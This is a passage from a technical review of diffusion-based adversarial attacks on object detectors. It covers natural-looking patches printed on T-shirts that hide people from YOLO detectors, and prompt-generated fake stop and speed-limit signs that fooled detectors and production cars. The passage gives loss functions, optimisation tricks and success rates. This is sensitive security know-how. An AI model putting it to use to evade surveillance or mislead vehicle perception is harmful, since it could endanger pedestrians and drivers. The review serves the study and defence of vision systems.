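Of the diffusion patches, the one optimised against all nine detectors gives the lowest average mAP, 32.35, but it is weaker on each detector than the patch made specifically for that detector. On YOLOv4, for example, mAP is 44.45 with the nine-detector patch and 14.47 with the YOLOv4 patch.

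Lin and colleagues conclude that their patches are stronger than the GAN patch, which averages 36.99. That comparison favours the diffusion model, because the GAN patch used gradients from YOLOv4-tiny alone, while the ensemble patch used gradients from every detector in the test. The diffusion patch optimised only on YOLOv4-tiny averages 38.35, slightly worse than the GAN patch.

The diffusion model has a clearer advantage when each patch attacks the detector it was made for. Its patches lower YOLOv3 to 28.53 and YOLOv4 to 14.47, compared with 34.93 and 22.63 for GAN patches. On YOLOv4-tiny the two are almost equal. The noise-like patch from 2019 was optimised on only one of the nine detectors but is stronger than the ensemble patch on all of them, so making a patch look natural still weakens the attack, even with the diffusion model.

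Another group, Yan, Zou and colleagues, retested several of the patches in *Diff-NAT* (2026), and most of their scores are within about one point of the originals. YOLOv4-tiny is an exception. The patch made for it scored 23.15 instead of 8.45, and the GAN patch scored 23.70 instead of 8.67 on the same detector. Since both scores rose by nearly the same amount, the cause is probably a difference in the detector or the test procedure.

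The choice of training photographs also affected the results. Lin and colleagues optimised YOLOv4-tiny patches on INRIA and on MPII, a dataset made for studying body poses. The INRIA patch lowered mAP to 8.45 on INRIA and 2.38 on MPII, while the MPII patch lowered it only to 15.59 and 6.10, so the INRIA patch was stronger even on MPII photographs. Lin and colleagues suggest that differences in the number of people, their position and the viewing angle may be responsible. The GAN patch trained on INRIA lowered mAP on MPII further, to 0.51.

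### Ratings and T-shirts

Lin and colleagues showed 114 people examples of what they meant by "natural", then asked them whether various patches looked natural. For the diffusion patch, 69.29% said yes, compared with 14.03% for the GAN patch and 2.63% for the patch by Thys and colleagues. A real photograph scored 99.99%. The first three percentages correspond to 79, 16 and 3 people out of 114, which suggests that each method was represented by a single picture.

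One picture is weak evidence for comparing two methods, and the result also depends on the survey. In the survey by Hu's group, a GAN-generated dog had scored 62.5%.

The second part of the survey is more informative because it compared several pairs of patches. For each pair, participants chose the more natural of a diffusion patch and a GAN patch made for the same detector. On average, 80.8% chose the diffusion patch, ranging from 64.0% for the YOLOv3-tiny and Faster R-CNN pairs to 93.0% for YOLOv4. Since the mAP results show that the two kinds of patch were roughly equally strong, the diffusion model's advantage is mainly that its patches look more natural.

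For the physical test, Lin and colleagues printed a 40 by 30 centimetre patch on T-shirts. Two people wore them about two metres from a webcam and moved back and forth and from side to side. Counting only the people who wore the shirts, YOLOv4-tiny had an mAP of 23.33 and 28.80 in two indoor scenes, and 22.72 and 24.50 in two outdoor scenes.

They also filmed two scenes to compare their shirt with one that carried the GAN patch. The diffusion shirt was stronger in both, with an mAP of 21.21 against 25.00 in one and 27.45 against 33.21 in the other. Differences of four to six points are small for a test with two people. They reported no score for a shirt with an ordinary dog picture, so it is not clear how much of the effect comes from the optimisation. Covering part of the body may account for some of it, since even the unoptimised picture lowered mAP on screen. The test gives little evidence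 of how well the shirt works at greater distances or when people turn away from the camera.

### Optimising the starting noise instead

In December 2023, Chen, Liu and colleagues presented the latent diffusion patch (LDP) in *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model*. They trained their own latent diffusion model on about 5,000 pictures of cats instead of using Stable Diffusion, so the training pictures, rather than a text prompt, determine what the patch shows.

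The optimisation also starts at a different place. Lin and colleagues take a finished picture, add noise to half the maximum level, and change that picture a little at a time. LDP generates a new cat from pure noise in every iteration and changes only the distribution from which that noise comes. A standard diffusion model draws its starting noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. LDP makes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ adjustable:

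$$z_T = \mu + \sigma\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Random sampling normally blocks the gradient, but this form puts all the randomness in $\epsilon$, so the gradient can pass through the denoising steps to $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Chen and colleagues do not specify whether each entry of the latent has its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but each presumably does, since a single pair shared by all entries would leave very little to optimise.

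As in the GAN attack, the optimiser could drift to values that give unrealistic pictures. LDP discourages this with a penalty, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the standard normal distribution:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \log \sigma^2\right)$$

The penalty is zero at $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$. It rises to 0.125 if $\mu$ moves to 0.5, and to about 0.81 if $\sigma$ doubles instead. Chen and colleagues print $\mu$ without the square, presumably by mistake, because the penalty would then keep falling as the mean became more negative. The GAN attack cut off latent values at a fixed limit, whereas the KL term allows larger deviations if they lower the detection loss enough. The full loss combines this penalty, weighted by 0.5, with the detection score, total variation and non-printability.

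$\mu$ and $\sigma$ therefore describe many possible cats. If $\sigma$ stays close to 1, different random draws can give noticeably different pictures, and the attack has to work for most of them. The detection loss may therefore favour a smaller $\sigma$, which makes the picture more predictable, while the KL penalty pushes $\sigma$ back towards 1.

LDP's results on INRIA are close to those of the GAN patches and not consistently better. Its patches lowered mAP to 11.73 on YOLOv2 and 31.96 on YOLOv3, slightly below the GAN's 12.06 and 34.93. LDP was weaker on YOLOv4-tiny, where it lowered mAP to 15.48 and the GAN to 8.67. The comparison on YOLOv4 is uncertain because Chen and colleagues give LDP's result as 19.34 in one table and 26.34 in another, and the GAN's 22.63 lies between the two.

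Patches transferred between detectors no more easily than with Stable Diffusion. The other four detectors scored between 48.69 and 57.30 against the patch optimised on YOLOv4, and YOLOv4 scored between 47.73 and 63.77 against the patches optimised on those detectors.

Thirty people gave the LDP cats an average naturalness score of 87.3 out of 100. The 69.29% for the Stable Diffusion patch is a share of yes-or-no votes from different people, so the two figures are not comparable.

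Chen and colleagues also printed the patches at 23 and 33 centimetres square and attached them to cardboard. People held them two to three metres from a phone camera, and the attack success rate on YOLOv3 was 75% indoors.

In that test, the detector labelled the patch itself as a cat. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the patch looks natural, and note that detectors did not recognise the GAN's Pomeranian as a dog. But a detector's label is a doubtful measure of how a picture looks to people, since YOLOv2 had also recognised the teddy bear in one of the conspicuous patches by Thys and colleagues.

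In another early method, He, She and colleagues (2024) built a predictor that estimates the attack success rate from the detector's output, and used its gradient to guide a pretrained diffusion model during denoising (*A Guided Diffusion-based Approach to Natural Adversarial Patch Generation*). They report that the resulting patches look more natural than those from earlier methods and are still highly effective.

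## Attacks made by prompt alone and their limits outdoors, 2023 to 2025

In August 2023, a month after Lin and colleagues published their diffusion patches, *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (Sato, Yue and colleagues, 2023) described the natural denoising diffusion (NDD) attack, which needs neither a detector's gradient nor any optimisation. The attacker types a prompt such as "blue stop sign" into an image generator and keeps the picture. Object detectors often mistake a blue square that reads "hello" for a stop sign, though people should not, since a real one is a red octagon with the word "STOP" on it.

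### Making an object appear

Most of the patches and textures described so far are hiding attacks, which make a detector miss a person or car. The NDD attack is an appearing attack, which makes the detector report an object that is not there, as some of the stickers from 2018 did. A hiding attack could cause a car to hit a pedestrian, while an appearing attack could make it brake for no reason in fast traffic.

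Hiding and appearing attacks also need different measures. To hide a person, a pattern has to push every valid box on that person below the threshold, even though the head, legs and outline still look human. An appearing attack needs only one box above the threshold and has no real object to suppress, so a high detection rate means that it works. A stricter threshold makes appearing attacks harder and hiding easier. Success with false stop signs is therefore weak evidence that a shirt designed by prompt alone would hide its wearer.

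### Removing one feature at a time

Sato and colleagues built a dataset of such images by changing four features in the prompt: shape, colour, text and pattern. They call these robust features because people rely on them to recognise objects. The prompts follow simple templates, such as "square stop sign" for shape or "stop sign with a checkerboard pattern paint on it" for pattern. Each feature can be present or absent, which gives 16 combinations, and the group generated 50 images for each combination.

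The main experiments used three generators, DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF, and three kinds of object: stop signs, fire hydrants and horses. Detectors had found these objects more often than others in preliminary trials, so the results may be better than they would be for a typical object. The dataset has since grown to 45,820 images of 15 kinds of object.

Five detectors trained on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, then processed the images at a threshold of 0.5. An image counted as a success if the detector reported at least one stop sign in it. The table gives the average over the five detectors.

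| Feature changed in the prompt | DALL-E 2 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DeepFloyd IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 74% | 98% |
| Shape | 86% | 37% | 66% |
| Colour | 87% | 67% | 88% |
| Text | 82% | 68% | 88% |
| Pattern | 51% | 68% | 82% |
| All four | 6% | 28% | 32% |

Detectors still found most of the stop signs when only one feature changed, except when Stable Diffusion 2 changed the shape. Changing all four features sharply lowered the detection rate, which also varied widely between detectors. With all four changed, YOLOv3 detected a stop sign in 60% of the DeepFloyd IF images, and YOLOv5 in none.

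Prompting a model to change a feature does not guarantee that the original feature is gone from the image. When the prompt asked Stable Diffusion 2 for a horse with a different shape, the detection rate rose from 84% to 98%, so the pictures presumably still showed recognisable horses. Having people check every image would have cost too much, so the group surveyed people about a small sample.

In that survey, 82 people answered yes or no to whether an image contained the object. Only 7% saw a stop sign in the DeepFloyd IF images with altered text, while detectors reported one in 88% of such images. These two figures are the paper's main result, but they come from different sets of images. The 88% covers all the images for that prompt type, while the participants saw three images per prompt, chosen from those that had fooled at least one detector.

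The same survey included images from BigSleep, which uses CLIP to steer a GAN towards a prompt. Detectors found far fewer stop signs in these images, and Sato and colleagues conclude that the effect is much stronger in diffusion models. But at most 4% of people recognised the objects in BigSleep's images, even when no feature had been removed, so the difference may only reflect image quality.

### Do non-robust features explain the effect?

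Sato and colleagues suggest that diffusion models add non-robust features to their pictures. The idea comes from earlier work by Ilyas and colleagues, who argued that neural networks learn two kinds of feature. Robust features, such as an octagonal outline, are ones people also use. Non-robust features are subtle patterns that help a network predict the right class but mean nothing to people. A generator that has learned to associate such patterns with the words "stop sign" may reproduce them even when the prompt changes everything a person would recognise.

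To test this, they trained two image classifiers of the same design. The normal one learned from ordinary photographs cropped from COCO. The "robustified" one learned from versions of such photographs meant to keep only the robust features. If the altered stop signs fool networks through non-robust features, they should fool the robustified classifier less often.

The normal and robustified classifiers both recognised 93% of the stop signs from the plain prompt. With all four features changed, the normal classifier still chose "stop sign" for 78% of the images. The robustified one did so for 61%, which is 17 percentage points lower but still high for a classifier that is supposed to ignore non-robust features. Much of the effect probably comes from visible cues that the prompts left in place, such as a flat panel on a post.

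The results for each generator fit the explanation less well. The table compares these results with the detection rates from the previous experiment. Both sets are for images with the four features changed.

| Generator | Five detectors | Normal classifier | Robustified classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 6% | 70% | 34% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 28% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepFloyd IF | 32% | 98% | 92% |

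The gap between the two classifiers is widest for DALL-E 2, whose images fooled the detectors least, and narrowest for DeepFloyd IF, whose images fooled them most. If non-robust features were the main cause, one would expect the opposite order. However, three generators are too few to be conclusive, and results from classifiers may not carry over to detectors, because a classifier must assign every image to a class it knows, while a detector can return no detections.

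The other two objects add little support. For fire hydrants, the robustified classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to 24% and the normal one's from 97% to 55%. Nearly all of the difference between these drops comes from DeepFloyd IF, because with the other two generators the normal classifier lost slightly more accuracy than the robustified one. The test failed for horses because the robustified classifier recognised only 26% of those generated from the plain prompt, and the altered training photographs no longer looked like horses.

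Another possible cause is that generators and detectors learn from the same photographs. Sato and colleagues split three small image datasets in half and trained diffusion models and classifiers on each half. The classifiers recognised generated images about equally well whether or not they had been trained on the same half as the diffusion model, with differences of at most four percentage points. This makes it unlikely that both models had memorised the same individual pictures. They could still have learned similar general patterns, because two halves of one dataset contain the same kinds of picture. The test also included no generated images with features removed.

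Sato and colleagues did not test a simpler possible explanation. The stop sign is the only road sign among COCO's classes, so a detector trained on COCO is not trained to distinguish it from other signs. A blue square sign may score highly as a stop sign because it resembles none of the detector's other classes. Sato and colleagues say that their evidence does not settle the cause, partly because Ilyas and colleagues did not design their method for generated images.

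A test on a real car is some evidence against that simpler account, since a commercial system presumably learns from many kinds of sign. Sato, Yue and colleagues printed 11 images on ordinary paper and held them in front of the cameras of a Tesla Model 3. The car's display showed a stop sign for eight of them (73%). The group had picked images that scored high on the open detectors, so this figure does not apply to an arbitrary prompt. Their *Supplementary Material* lists the prompts. The only DeepFloyd IF image failed, while two Google Duet images made with the plain prompt "stop sign" succeeded, although they did not look like stop signs. The attacks were less reliable at other distances, and the group did not consider them an immediate threat to a fast-moving car.

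### Placing the images in street scenes

The detection rates above come from pictures that contain little besides the sign. To test the effect of a street scene, Xing, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *MAGIC*, pasted each stop-sign image released by Sato and colleagues into a photograph of a street and, at the same position and size, onto a black background. YOLOv5 generally detected fewer stop signs in the street photographs, and the size of the drop depended on the prompt.

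Detection also depended on the street scene. YOLOv5 detected one of the images as a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80 in one scene but missed it in another, at the same position and size. Xing and colleagues then tested nine positions and four sizes. Large images received similar scores in every position, but the scores of small images varied considerably. Some of the positions, such as the middle of the sky, were physically impossible.

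Their own method, MAGIC, chooses the prompt and the position together. It uses GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, in three roles, which they call agents:

1. The generation agent writes a prompt for Stable Diffusion 2 that should produce something a detector reports as a stop sign and people regard as abstract art.
2. The deployment agent receives the street photograph with its regions outlined and numbered. It picks a plausible surface, such as a wall or a pole, and a size for the picture.
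3. The examination agent runs the target detector on the combined image. A separate language model rates from 0 to 1 how natural the position and size look. If either score is too low, the agent proposes changes, following written rules with examples such as a yellow triangular stop sign, and the process starts again.

MAGIC is a query-based black-box attack: it uses the detector's output but not its gradient. In tests on six street photographs with three detectors, its average attack success rate was 79% to 91%, depending on the scene. When placed at random positions, the released images with altered text succeeded 40% to 50% of the time, while those with all four features altered succeeded only 5% to 10% of the time. Letting the deployment agent choose the position of the altered-text images raised their success rate by at most about five percentage points.

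Most of MAGIC's advantage comes from retrying with feedback on the detection score. In the first scene, the generation agent alone succeeded in 3.33% of cases, and adding the deployment agent raised this to 5.33%. Generation with feedback but without the placement steps reached 45.00%, and the complete system reached 80.66%. GPT-4o's first prompts were thus much weaker than the simple templates. The comparison with the released images is uneven because Sato and colleagues had not adapted their images to the scene or the detector. At a stricter threshold of 0.8, MAGIC's rate in the first scene fell to 58.66%, and the best of the released sets reached 29.11%.

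It is less clear whether people would overlook MAGIC's pictures. The naturalness rating covers only position and size, so a picture that looked exactly like a stop sign could pass both checks. A language model also produced the final naturalness scores, and Xing and colleagues report no survey asking people whether they saw a stop sign. They printed several pictures and photographed them at real sites, where the pictures could fool all three detectors, though the detectors' confidence was usually lower than on screen. They report only individual examples from these sites, with no success rate, and none of the tests covered bad weather or darkness.

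### DiffSign and tests on the road

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) judge the NDD attack to be of limited use in physical conditions. Two of them, Ningfei Wang and Qi Alfred Chen, had also worked on the original attack. The team's evidence comes from a simulation in which they pasted images into 1,000 varied backgrounds, with random changes in size and rotations of up to 15 degrees, and ran eight detectors. NDD images without the word "STOP" succeeded in 15.3% of cases on average. Images with the word reached 45.8%, but 68% of survey participants took those for real stop signs, compared with 26% for the images without it.

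Their method, DiffSign, gives up the main simplification of the NDD attack and uses the detector's gradient again. It adjusts the starting latent of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and the encoding of the empty prompt. The detection loss is

$$L_d = \frac{1}{|C_f|}\sum_{c \in C_f} \max(0,\; T - s_c)^2$$

where $C_f$ contains the boxes that overlap the pasted picture most, $s_c$ is a box's score for the target sign, and $T$ is the detector's threshold. With $T = 0.5$, a box that scores 0.3 adds 0.04 to the sum before averaging, and a box above 0.5 adds nothing. The loss pushes scores up, whereas a hiding attack pushes them down.

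Restricting the loss to these boxes helps when a generator draws whole scenes, because the optimiser may otherwise add extra signs in the background or make only part of the picture effective. DiffSign also crops the picture to the main object after the detector has found the target sign.

A second loss keeps the sign's usual features out of the picture. Ma and colleagues remove the words for the sign from the prompt and keep only the new element, for example "with a ghost on it". CLIP then measures how well the picture matches this shortened prompt:

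$$L_s = 1 - \cos\big(E_i(X),\, E_t(\rho_m)\big)$$

Here $E_i$ and $E_t$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $X$ is the picture and $\rho_m$ is the shortened prompt. Leaving out this CLIP loss raised the success rate for stop signs from 82.2% to 88.6%, but the word "STOP" often reappeared. Leaving out the detection loss instead lowered the rate to 0.9%, so the prompt alone contributed very little here. The 0.9% rate does not refute the original NDD results, because the remaining CLIP loss draws the picture towards the ghost and does nothing to preserve the stop sign.

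The attack also depends on how well Stable Diffusion can draw the sign. It draws Chinese speed-limit signs poorly, and the success rate for them was only 14.6%. Ma and colleagues therefore converted a picture of a real sign into a starting latent and wrote a prompt that replaced one of the sign's features, such as the number with a robot. This raised the rate to 82.5%. The same step made little difference for stop signs, which Stable Diffusion already draws well.

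In the simulation with eight detectors, DiffSign succeeded in 82.7% of cases. Of the survey's 121 participants, 21% took its pictures for real stop signs. 41% thought such a picture was likely to appear in daily life, which is more than the 18% for NDD images without "STOP" but still a minority.

For the outdoor tests, Ma and colleagues printed posters of 60 by 60 centimetres and filmed them from different angles at distances of up to 30 metres. YOLOv5, the detector whose gradient they had used, detected the false signs in 83.3% of video frames on average, but the rate for the stop sign fell from 85.4% in sunshine to 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. The rate for the speed-limit sign stayed above 96% in all three conditions.

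The stop-sign posters transferred well to most other detectors in sunshine and from straight ahead. Faster R-CNN detected the sign in every frame. YOLOv4 detected it in 64% of frames, but in only 17% at 25 to 30 metres. DETR's detection rate differed greatly between tests, at 99% with the printed posters and 42% in the simulation.

An attack's range matters because a car needs time to react. In a driving simulator, the car stopped for the DiffSign picture in all ten runs and for the NDD pictures in none. Ma and colleagues also drove two production cars from different brands past printed pictures ten times for each arrangement. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a children-crossing warning in 97% of these runs. These tests excluded stop signs because one of the cars does not recognise them.

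Commercial systems can keep a sign in memory after a brief detection, so Ma and colleagues argue that the stop-sign attack could still work at night despite the missed frames. They tested the cars only on a sunny afternoon. They also write that nobody yet understands well why such images still work when printed and when used against other detectors.

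## Where the detector's gradient enters the diffusion model, 2024 to 2026

DiffSign reintroduced the detector's gradient because prompts alone were not effective enough outdoors. Researchers making patches that hide people from detectors had always used this gradient, and between 2024 and 2026 they tried applying it at different points in the diffusion model. Lin and colleagues had gradually changed a finished picture, adding noise and redrawing it in each iteration. The newer methods change the starting noise, the text input, or a partly noised version of a chosen picture.

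*AdvLogo* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2024) changes the starting noise together with part of the text input. *Prompt-Guided Environmentally Consistent Adversarial Patch* (PG-ECAP; Li, Yan and colleagues, 2024) also changes the noise, but penalises the patch for drifting from its prompt. BadPatch (Wang and colleagues) starts from a picture the user chooses. Diff-NAT (Yan and colleagues) lets the subject of the picture change during the attack.

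| Method | Starting point | What the optimiser changes | What keeps the picture natural | Denoising steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvLogo | Random noise | The noise, as Fourier coefficients, and the encoding of the empty prompt | A fixed prompt and a limit on each coefficient | 20 |
| PG-ECAP | Random noise | The noise | Two losses that compare the patch with its first version | 7 |
| BadPatch | A chosen picture, half-noised | The half-noised latent | An accurate reconstruction and a limit on the change | 25 |
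| Diff-NAT | Random noise | The noise and the vector for one word of the prompt | The generator itself and a limit on the noise | 50 |

### Backpropagation through many denoising steps

All four methods compute the detection loss on a finished patch but need its gradient at an earlier stage of sampling. According to *IDATA* (2026), which covers whole-image attacks, the memory for exact backpropagation grows roughly in proportion to the number of denoising steps between that stage and the finished patch or image. These whole-image attacks therefore tend to work on a latent with little noise, often only a tenth of the way up the noise schedule, which also keeps the gradient from exploding.

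Lin and colleagues estimated the memory use of their own attack, and at that rate the 25 steps of BadPatch would take about 109 GB, more than four times what their graphics card held. *SCA* (2024), another attack on whole images, ran into the same memory overflow and calls the usual workaround, which BadPatch also uses, "Skip Gradient".

Two denoising steps are enough to show what this approximation leaves out. Each has the derivative $a_t + b_t J_t$, where $J_t$ is the derivative of the U-Net's noise estimate and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are fixed numbers, so the chain rule gives

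$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_2} = (a_1 + b_1 J_1)(a_2 + b_2 J_2) = a_1 a_2 + a_1 b_2 J_2 + a_2 b_1 J_1 + b_1 b_2 J_1 J_2$$

Every term with a $J$ requires a backward pass through the U-Net. The skipped gradient treats the noise estimates as constants, so every $J$ becomes zero and only $a_1 a_2$ remains. For any number of steps, the remaining product simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_t} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

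Halfway up Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, where BadPatch starts, this constant is about 1.9.

The approximation loses two kinds of information, the first of which is how different parts of the picture affect each other. It assumes that each entry of the noisy latent influences only the same entry of the finished latent, but the U-Net's attention layers relate distant regions, so a change near a dog's ear can alter its muzzle.

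The approximation also leaves out the effect of the U-Net's denoising. If the U-Net completely removes a small change to the latent as noise, the true derivative is zero. The skipped gradient is still 1.9, so the optimiser may keep making changes that never appear in the finished patch.

The sampler still runs every step forward with the full network, so the detection loss is correct for the patch it produces, and only the direction of the next update is approximate. The approximation probably slows optimisation or weakens the final patch, but the reported test scores remain valid.

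The skipped gradient cannot adjust the text input at all. An encoded prompt affects the latent only through the U-Net, so if the attack ignores the U-Net's derivative, the gradient for the prompt is zero. Miao and colleagues want to change the encoding of the empty prompt, $\varnothing$, and therefore keep the U-Net's derivative for one step, the first and noisiest one:

$$\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_T} \approx \frac{a_T + b_T J_T}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{T-1}}}, \qquad \frac{\partial z_0}{\partial \varnothing_T} \approx \frac{b_T}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{T-1}}}\,\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial \varnothing_T}$$

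The coefficients in their paper mistakenly put a negative number under a square root, so the versions here come directly from the DDIM formula. They acknowledge that the noise estimates change when the latent changes, so they recompute the estimates after every update. They do not compare the result with an exact gradient.

PG-ECAP avoids much of the memory problem by using only seven denoising steps, a compromise between image quality and computation. At the rates Lin's group measured, exact backpropagation would need about 35 GB. Yan and colleagues sample with 50 steps and do not explain how they handle the memory, although their patches are only 256 by 256 pixels, so each step needs less memory than at Stable Diffusion's usual 512.

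### Changing the noise without spoiling the picture

AdvLogo, by Miao and colleagues, is based on the hypothesis that every subject has an adversarial region. For a dog, this region contains pictures that look like a dog to people but disturb a detector. Two noise-free pictures of dogs can be far apart, so small steps may not lead from an ordinary one to an adversarial one. Enough noise makes the two nearly indistinguishable and easier to move between. AdvLogo therefore changes the latent at its noisiest and lets the denoising steps turn it into a dog.

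Stable Diffusion needs this latent to look like standard normal noise. LDP, the cat-patch method of 2023, used a KL penalty to keep it that way. AdvLogo instead applies a Fourier transform, which rewrites the latent as a sum of waves of different lengths and directions. Each wave has a coefficient with a real and an imaginary part. The optimiser changes these coefficients, and an inverse transform turns them back into a latent.

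Since each coefficient depends on every entry of the latent, a change to one coefficient changes every entry by a small amount. Miao and colleagues also keep the real and imaginary parts within 30 of their starting values. In a 4 by 64 by 64 latent of standard normal noise, each part typically has a size of about 90, so it can change by roughly a third of its usual size.

This limit prevents changes that a limit on the entries themselves would permit. Suppose the optimiser raised all 16,384 entries by 0.3. Each change is small for a standard normal value, but random noise would practically never shift together like this, and the generator might produce a distorted picture. In the Fourier domain, the same shift would change a single coefficient by 4,915, far beyond the limit.

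In the examples that Miao's group shows, patches optimised directly on the latent's entries are visibly less clear than those optimised in the Fourier domain. The group also rated how attractive the patches look, using a pretrained model rather than a survey of people, and AdvLogo scored higher than the GAN patches by Hu's group.

AdvLogo also changes a second input, the encoding of the empty prompt. Classifier-free guidance uses this encoding, so changing it also alters the picture. AdvLogo keeps the encoding of the actual prompt, "a dog, 8k", fixed to preserve the subject. DiffSign later adjusted the empty prompt's encoding for road signs.

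The two changes work much better together. For patches made on YOLOv2, the average mAP on six other detectors was 73.92 without any optimisation, 71.70 with only the encoding optimised, 55.42 with only the noise optimised, and 44.13 with both optimised. On YOLOv2 itself, optimising the encoding as well as the noise lowered mAP only from 39.82 to 37.60, so the main benefit of optimising the encoding was better transfer.

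PG-ECAP is designed to produce a patch that looks natural and matches its surroundings. For a green outdoor setting, Li and colleagues used the prompt "a picture full of leaf-like green colors". Optimising the starting noise without further constraints gradually moved the patch away from this description, so they added two penalties.

The prompt alignment loss uses the generator's cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each region of the picture responds to each word. The program saves the maps from the first, unoptimised picture, $A^{init}_{ij}$, for each denoising step $i$ and network layer $j$. It then compares them with the current maps:

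$$\mathcal{L}_{prompt} = 1 - \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \cos\big(A_{ij},\, A^{init}_{ij}\big)$$

The loss is zero as long as the words affect the same regions as before. The latent alignment loss compares the finished latent with its first version:

$$\mathcal{L}_{latent} = 1 - e^{-(z_0 - z_0^{init})^2}$$

An entry that moves by 0.5 adds 0.22 to this penalty, and one that moves by 2 adds 0.98. Larger moves add little more, because no entry can add more than 1. The penalty therefore discourages moderate changes but does little to pull back an entry that has already moved far.

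Larger weights on the prompt-alignment and latent-alignment penalties made the patches look more natural but weakened the attack. Li's group settled on weights of 5 for prompt alignment, 0.1 for latent alignment and 1 for the detection loss.

Both penalties compare the patch with the first picture generated from the prompt, not with the surroundings, so the match to the surroundings depends on how well a few words describe the place and how well Stable Diffusion renders them. A new environment requires a new prompt and a new optimisation. Patches made from prompts for a desert grid and an ocean-like pattern reduced YOLOv5's average mAP to 19.9, compared with 16.0 for the leaf pattern and 91.5 without a patch.

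### Starting from a chosen picture

With BadPatch, the user supplies a picture instead of describing one. The attack needs a noisy latent that Stable Diffusion will turn back into exactly this picture, because random noise would produce a picture with different details.

DDIM inversion finds such a latent by running the deterministic sampler in reverse. It encodes the picture and then moves up the noise schedule step by step:

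$$z_{t+1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)$$

This reversal is approximate. To undo the step from $z_{t+1}$ to $z_t$, the program would need the network's noise estimate at $z_{t+1}$, which it has not computed yet, so it uses the estimate at $z_t$ instead. The two are usually close, but classifier-free guidance amplifies the error, according to *Stylistic Attribute Control in Latent Diffusion Models* (2026). At a guidance scale of 7.5, an error of 0.01 in the estimate for the prompt becomes 0.075. Over many steps, the reconstruction drifts from the original picture.

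Null-text inversion, a technique by Mokady and colleagues for editing photographs, corrects this drift. *Negative-prompt Inversion* (2023) describes the procedure. The program first uses DDIM inversion to record the latents $z_t^*$ on the way up. It then denoises from the top, and at each step adjusts the encoding of the empty prompt until the result lands on the recorded latent:

$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\; \big\lVert z_{t-1}^* - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t, t, c, \varnothing_t) \big\rVert^2$$

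Here $c$ is the encoded prompt and $\bar z_t$ is the latent that the corrected steps have produced so far. Each step gets its own $\varnothing_t$, and the next step continues from the corrected latent. The generator's weights and the prompt do not change.

This small optimisation at every step takes time. *Negative-prompt Inversion* avoids it by using the prompt's encoding in place of the empty prompt's. This makes the two noise estimates in the guidance formula identical, so the difference that guidance amplifies is zero. BadPatch uses the slower null-text version, but runs it only once per source picture, before the attack begins.

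BadPatch inverts the picture through only 25 of the usual 50 steps, which Wang and colleagues call incomplete diffusion optimisation. The noise level is about the same as in the 2023 attack by Lin's group, which drew new random noise in every iteration. BadPatch uses fixed noise from the inversion, so the unchanged latent always reproduces the source picture. The optimiser therefore starts from the user's picture and works on one version of it.

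The attack then changes the half-noised latent by at most 0.5. Its entries have a standard deviation of about 1, so the limit allows substantial changes while keeping the latent near its starting point. The limit presumably also helps keep the null-text encodings accurate, since the program fitted them to the original path and they become less accurate as the latent moves away from it.

AdvLogo adjusts the encoding of the empty prompt to make the detector perform worse. BadPatch adjusts this encoding before the attack to reproduce the picture, then keeps it fixed during the attack because the skipped gradient could not change it.

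The two methods also differ in their detection losses. BadPatch averages the scores of all boxes that overlap a labelled person, while AdvLogo averages the squared confidence of all detected boxes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{det} = \frac{1}{\sum_i M_i}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M_i} s_{ij}^2$$

where $M_i$ is the number of boxes in photograph $i$ and $s_{ij}$ is the confidence of a box. Squaring gives confident boxes more influence. The gradient for a box with a confidence of 0.9 is three times that for a box at 0.3, whereas a plain average treats them equally. Diff-NAT still uses only the highest score in each photograph, like the 2023 attack.

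BadPatch can use a mask to make patches in shapes other than squares, such as the outline of a cartoon figure. The mask marks the pixels that belong to the motif, and the shirt remains visible around them. The print looks more ordinary but leaves less area for the attack than a full square of the same width.

### Letting the subject change

Yan and colleagues sort earlier natural-looking patches into three types, according to what the attacker fixes in advance:

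- In some methods, the attacker fixes a style. The optimiser changes pixels freely, but the result must look like a cartoon, for example. Legitimate Adversarial Patches (LAP, 2021) belongs here.
- In others, the attacker chooses a picture, and the optimiser changes its pixels while staying close to the original. An example is the Dynamic Adversarial Patch (DAP, 2024).
- In the rest, the attacker fixes a subject such as "a dog", and the optimiser changes the latent of a GAN or a diffusion model. Yan's group places the GAN patches of 2021, the diffusion patches of 2023, AdvLogo and PG-ECAP in this group.

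BadPatch is not on their list. It would fall between the last two types, since it starts from a chosen picture but changes that picture through a diffusion model's latent.

Yan and colleagues conclude that, in all three types, whatever makes the patch look natural also restricts the search and so weakens the attack. Hu's group reached a similar conclusion about GAN patches in 2021, but attributed the weakness to detectors' robustness to natural-looking distortions. Yan and colleagues attribute it to the attacker's manual choices. They think pictures can be both natural and strongly adversarial, but may not show the subject the attacker chose, such as a dog.

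Diff-NAT makes the subject of the picture adjustable. It starts with the prompt "A high quality image of a dog". Before the text encoder processes a prompt, it looks up a vector for each word or part of a word. Diff-NAT treats the vector for "dog" as a variable and keeps the others fixed. The detector's gradient changes this vector, which need not match any word afterward, so the picture can turn from a dog into a bird or into something between known subjects.

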